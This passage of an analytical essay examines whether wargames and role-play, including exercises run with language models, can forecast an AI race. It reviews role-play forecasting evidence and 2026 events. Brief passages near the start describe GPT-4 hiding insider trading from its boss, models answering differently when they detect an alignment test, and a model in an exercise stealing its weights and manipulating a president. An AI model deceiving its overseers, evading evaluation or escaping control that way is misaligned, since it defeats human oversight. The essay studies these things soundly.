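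*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. The researchers hadn't told it to lie, but they had supplied the role, the objective and the pressure to perform. An exercise assigns goals to its AI player on purpose, so this isn't a problem for the game, but the model's performance isn't evidence that the model is misaligned.

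Safety training could also make a language model less realistic as a misaligned AI. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, and all nine took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model playing the misaligned AI might similarly hold back because of its training rather than because the plan was bad. A model may also answer differently if it recognises an alignment test, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

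Models have probably learned from stories about AI takeovers, quite possibly including *AI 2027*, just as they have from Cold War strategists. A model that steals its own weights and manipulates a president in an exercise may therefore be repeating a familiar plot. A model that plans better than people could find a new strategy, but a human facilitator would still have to judge whether it would work.

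### Language models as referees

Another model can already make that judgement. Hogan and Brennen built software in which language models can run every part of a game, including a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. A game that takes people 20 minutes or more takes the models under a minute. Hogan and Brennen think adjudication may be the hardest part, because the referee has to turn conflicting plans into a believable story. Their referee sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that the players hadn't made. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions made it introduce outside events, which was the job of "Nature" in the old RAND games.

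Seminars at the US Army War College (2026) have tried using language models to speed up adjudication. Panda and Reddie, who oppose replacing human players, also see a use for models that help a human referee judge unusual moves. A model may need the most supervision when it judges clever moves. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), which used a language model to run a role-playing game, most players found that it often misunderstood the intentions behind their actions. The models were small and old, so newer ones may do better. But the design also created a conflict, because a referee that protects a coherent plot will resist players who try to change it. An AI race exercise with a planned story has the same conflict.

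Using a model also doesn't remove chance from a game, although Contrary Research promises players "no dice" and "no luck". The AI judges that Epstein tested changed about one ruling in seven when they judged the same actions freely a second time. Players can't see the odds of such a change as they can with dice.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform policy or crisis planning without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Matlin names five ways such games can fail. The subject is strategic wargaming in general, but in an AI race exercise the five might look like this:

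| Failure | How it might look in an AI race exercise |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who already wants to nationalise an AI company cites the game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that a theft of model weights fails, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | The model playing China starts to reason like a neutral assistant |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | Every team acts cautiously, but the referee's story turns into an arms race |
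| Failure of strategic imagination | The model playing the AI tries only familiar takeover plots |

Exercises with human players can have versions of all five problems. People also misuse results, give unexplained rulings and run out of ideas. Using a language model increases the scale of these problems, because one model can play several roles, referee the game and repeat the same bias in a thousand runs.

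League and Dawson argue for using more AI in wargames, though not in reply to Matlin. They expect AI systems to inform national security decisions at every level, and want games to include those systems so that researchers can see how they perform in a crisis. Matlin also supports using wargames to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. To address the models' flaws, League and Dawson propose calibrating the models through repeated, controlled experiments. That could work for a model playing a president, because researchers can compare it with experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did, but they have nothing to compare with a model playing a misaligned superintelligence.

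## Whether role-play predicts real decisions

Researchers can test how well players imitate managers, ministers and trade unions, but not how well they imitate a superintelligence. In these tests, researchers take a past conflict, disguise the names, ask people to act it out, and see whether the players reach the same decision as the real parties. Role-play does surprisingly well. Whether that makes it useful for studying an AI race depends on what someone wants to conclude from the game.

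If China sabotages an American data centre in a game to stop a rival's AI, that one game is enough to support the claim that such an attack is possible, as long as engineers and intelligence officers can confirm that each step would work. To claim that an attack is likely, the organiser would need many games with varied rules and players, and some record showing that events common in such games are also common in reality. A more ambitious claim, that China will sabotage an American data centre before the end of 2028, needs a definition of sabotage, a prediction written down in advance, and earlier forecasts by the same method that turned out to be right.

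### Acting out real conflicts

Most of the evidence comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict would decide. Some participants, mostly students, read a description of the conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who study mathematically how each party's best choice depends on what the others do, received the same material by email and could take as long as they liked. The role-players, also mostly students, each read about their role before the conflict. They then met and bargained in character, often for up to an hour, and recorded which decision on the list they had reached. If they ran out of time, they recorded what they thought the group would have decided.

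Across six conflicts, 64% of 158 role-plays matched the real decision. In comparison, 21 game theorists were right in 37% of their 99 forecasts, and unaided participants were right in 28% of 207 forecasts. Choosing at random would have been right 27% of the time.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one in which the two sides never met. The combined results were:

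| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| A manufacturer offers to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
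| A steel company's managers argue over new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee challenges her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play was the most accurate method for all eight conflicts. If it were only as good as game theory, the chance of it being more accurate every time would be 1 in 256. But when Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, conflict managers and others to guess each method's accuracy, the median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

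Role-play's benefit seems to come from the interaction between participants. In *Role thinking*, a study of nine conflicts, people tried to predict decisions by imagining themselves in each party's position. Naval postgraduate students, whom the study counts as experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, barely better than the 28% expected from chance. Groups that acted out the conflicts were right 60% of the time. An analyst who imagines alone how Beijing would reply to an American offer is using the same method as the students.

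Casting seems to matter less. In some of the steel company role-plays, Green gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups matched the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with random casting. In the water dispute, students played the governments of Iraq and Syria, whose armies were massing on their shared border in 1975. Nine of ten groups matched the real decision. This weakens the objection that Europeans and Americans can't play Chinese leaders, though only for a single decision with a few options.

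### A board that keeps selling a dangerous drug

The conflict Green dropped in 2005 is the one most like an AI company's decision to deploy. In *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), participants played the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, after regulators recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. Armstrong ran these sessions in 12 countries. None of the 83 boards withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it while fighting the ban in every way they could, as Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, only 2% said they would keep marketing the drug.

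Meeting as a group also affected players' decisions. In a version by other researchers, 39% of people who voted alone as a board member wanted to withdraw the drug, but no board did so after a meeting. Players in Intelligence Rising similarly talked about safety and then deployed. The Panalba sessions suggest that this behavior isn't limited to games, since Upjohn's real board made the same choice as most players. But Armstrong invented some details to make the case more extreme, and the harm fell on customers. Directors who deploy an unsafe superintelligence would expect to die with everyone else, which might make them more careful than Upjohn's directors.

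In the Upjohn case, game theorists did even better than the role-players, with 84% of their predictions correct. Green suggests that game theory works best when people act on calculated self-interest, as the Upjohn board did.

### What the critics found

Armstrong concedes that researchers who test methods on past conflicts may choose ones that would surprise experts. The results suggest that this happened. Unaided participants did much worse than random choice on the museum occupation, the football dispute and the supermarket plan. People with no insight should do about as well as chance, so doing much worse means that most people would have ruled out the real decision. Without those three conflicts, unaided participants average 43% and role-players 66%, which shrinks the gap from 31 percentage points to 23.

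The comparison with experts is also weaker than it sounds. Armstrong's chapter reports that role-play was right 56% of the time across five conflicts, compared with 16% for "unaided expert opinions". But many of those experts were ordinary participants whom Armstrong had asked for a prediction. Specialists in labour disputes might have done better on the nurses' strike.

Other researchers thought Green had been unfair to game theory. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the exchange, George Wright argued that game theory is better at forecasting general market behaviour than one-off conflicts. Gary Bolton argued that designing a role-play already requires some game theory. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that the criticisms didn't threaten the main conclusion. Armstrong argued in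 *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) that the biases in the design actually favoured game theory. But Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge, having supplied 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts.

Two commentaries had suggested that some kinds of conflict suit game theorists more than others, so Green added three new conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39%, from 26% on the five older conflicts, while role-players got 63%.

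A more serious problem is that the person describing a conflict usually knew how it had ended. A writer who knows that the nurses settled may unintentionally stress the facts that led to the settlement. The football dispute is an exception. Armstrong based the description on reports from February 1982, before negotiations began, and six of ten role-plays ended in a strike. Armstrong published the prediction in a Philadelphia newspaper that July, well before the players went on strike, but this is only one forecast.

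All these tests come from Green, Armstrong and their collaborators. A team with no stake in the method would need to repeat them, preferably on ongoing conflicts.

### How far an AI race resembles these conflicts

Avin and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that role-play can forecast better than unaided judgement. They also borrow two of Armstrong's conditions for using role-play, both of which an AI race meets: the parties are in conflict, and large changes are coming.

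Armstrong also found that role-play works best with two parties, and that its advantage can disappear when there are many. Washington and Lee University has held mock party conventions since 1908 to predict presidential candidates. Up to 1984, in the years when opinion polls were available, the conventions were right 8 times out of 12, as often as the polls. Intelligence Rising has four teams, which usually form two blocs, so it is closer to Green's conflicts than to a convention. But a real race also includes legislatures, chipmakers, allies and voters.

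A more important difference is that each of Green's role-plays predicted only one decision. In a game that covers ten years, a wrongly predicted decision in the second turn changes the situation players face in the third. If players match the real decision 62% of the time, they will get five decisions in a row right only 9% of the time. At the 90% accuracy of the water dispute, they would get all five right 59% of the time.

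Green scored the role-players' decisions themselves, so the role-plays also needed no referee. In Intelligence Rising, if Chinese players decide to attack Alphabet, the facilitator and the dice determine whether the attack works, and the next decision depends on that result. Green's experiments give some reason to trust the players' decision to attack, but no reason to trust the ruling on whether the attack works.

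They are therefore better evidence for a narrow exercise than for one that simulates a whole race. Ten groups could act out whether China would accept a particular offer of chip inspections, with half of them using a different description of the situation, as Armstrong recommends. That exercise would be a lot like the water dispute, and much more like it than a decade-long race that ends in superintelligence.

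### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The most famous role-plays that seemed to predict real events are the Pentagon's SIGMA games about the Vietnam War, which ran from 1962 to 1967. Players included the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, the air force general Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Hoover Institution says the games anticipated when the US would begin bombing and land marines at Da Nang. They also indicated that the war might need as many as 500,000 American troops, and about that many were there by the end of 1967. According to War on the Rocks, the games repeatedly showed, even when the scenario changed, that bombing alone wouldn't win the war and that the US couldn't keep it limited or control how it escalated.

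Armstrong counts a Vietnam exercise among the successes of role-play. In it, high-ranking officers found that limited bombing would fail, and that even unlimited bombing was worse than not bombing at all. But players may bring a correct judgement to a game rather than reach it by playing. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a press account of a secret government study, says that the study's committee doubted from the start that bombing would make North Vietnam surrender. In the committee's war game, the US Army's chief of staff made clear that he wouldn't give in if he were North Vietnam. The game may only have given the committee a vivid way to express what it already thought.

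It also matters who supplied the correct details. If the staff who wrote a scenario chose the date of the marine landing, the date's accuracy shows how well they knew the military's plans, and the players deserve no credit for it.

Picking out successes afterwards can also make the games look more predictive than they were. If the Pentagon ran 50 political games and each had a 5% chance of resembling later events by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 92%. Someone who knows how the Cold War ended can also cite the RAND game in which nobody used nuclear weapons as a success and leave out the one in which players dropped hydrogen bombs. SIGMA's repeated results make luck a less likely explanation, but a fair score would still have to include everything the players got wrong.

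Executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once role-played the managers of competing generators. They ignored the result because it was so different from what they believed, but a manager later told Green that it had "foretold the future". Company stories like this are weak evidence, because a company whose role-play had been wrong would have had no reason to mention it.

There is little evidence that SIGMA influenced American policy, according to the Hoover Institution. This apparent lack of influence made its prediction easier to check. If President Johnson had heeded the warning and never bombed North Vietnam, nobody would know whether the bombing would have failed. The same problem would arise if an AI exercise persuaded governments to prevent the race it depicted.

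### The AI exercises against events up to December 2026

Intelligence Rising matches reality best in its technology schedule, which was deliberately fast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the schedule held up well to 2024, while many experts and professional forecasters expected too little progress. But the designers chose the schedule before anybody played, so its accuracy isn't evidence that players' decisions are realistic.

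The designers did worse at predicting which companies would matter. They included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small companies were producing the most innovative AI. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began as start-ups, were two of the three companies with the strongest public models. Newer versions of the game have an OpenAI team, which makes the game more realistic for players but can't count as a prediction, because organisers added the team after OpenAI had become important.

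American companies in the games usually sided with their government, and quite a few agreed to build autonomous weapons for it, sometimes in secret. By contrast, the real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

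The majority of the appeals court agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

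Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms doesn't show that the games predict real decisions, because acceptance would have fit them too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list tension over autonomous weapons as a recurring pattern, and company teams sometimes refused the government's requests but often accepted them. Anthropic didn't follow the more specific pattern, in which a company bargains and then joins the national bloc, though one company's refusal doesn't show what the others will do.

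In the games, treaties usually came late and broke down because somebody cheated. The US and China started talking in 2026, but about much less than a treaty. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the US had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had recommended setting up a private channel to China before a crisis, but they had not predicted that this would happen.

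Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

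This vagueness resembles the hurried deals in the games, which often had no inspections. But nobody can yet say whether the talks came late, because that depends on when somebody builds radically transformative AI. There is also no treaty to break, so the pattern of cheating in the games remains untested.

Most of the AI 2027 exercises can't be checked yet either, because the original version begins in April 2027. The Berkeley game that Mowshowitz described is a partial exception because it was set in 2026. In that game, the American government combined the country's AI companies into a single project, whereas the real companies remained rivals in 2026 and the government was in court with one of them. This mismatch comes from a single game, though, and its players were exploring an unusually fast scenario.

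### Why early matches can't validate the ending

Even a much better record of predicting these events would reveal little about how a race ends. Two people could agree completely about politics up to the final turn and still expect different endings. One might think that a finished superintelligence would probably be unsafe and that its builders would deploy it anyway, while the other thinks the builders would notice the danger and stop. Both would expect the same espionage, disputes and summits in 2026, so seeing those events happen wouldn't favour either view of the ending.

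The final decision has no real-world counterpart so far. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 involved unfinished models and much lower stakes. Intelligence Rising's safety roll represents the behaviour of a kind of system that nobody has built. Even if the game predicted politicians' decisions accurately, that would not show whether the roll's odds are right.

### Predictions registered before play

Organisers could still test whether their games predict the stages before the ending. Before playing, they would publish a list of questions about events that might happen within a year or two, such as whether the US government will take control of a leading AI company, whether the US and China will sign a written agreement that includes inspections, or whether a company will announce that a foreign state has stolen its model weights. Each question would need a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer.

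The share of games in which an event happens would then serve as its forecast probability. A standard score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose a company is nationalised in six games out of ten, which makes the forecast 60%, and a group that read the same briefing without playing forecasts 30%. If the real government then nationalises a company, the players score 0.16 and the other group scores 0.49. If it doesn't, the players score 0.36 and the other group scores 0.09.

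Forecasts from the games need to be compared with forecasts from people who didn't play, because a game could score well just by including well-informed players. If the games' forecasts were better on 65% of questions, organisers would need about 85 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more in practice, because questions about the same race aren't independent; one summit could settle several of them.

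How accurate a forecast looks also depends on what the question asks. In Green's football dispute, 88% of the game theorists predicted a strike, but only 29% chose the right length for it. Organisers who choose the question afterwards can therefore make the same forecasts look good or bad.

Because the games run on their own technology schedules, some questions should be tied to technical progress instead of calendar dates. Organisers could ask whether a government will restrict exports of a model within six months of a company announcing that it has automated most of its research. The forecast would remain usable if the technology arrived two years later than in the game. Intelligence Rising's facilitators could start with the 17 games for which they completed forms. They could count how often each event occurred and publish forecasts for those that haven't yet happened in reality.
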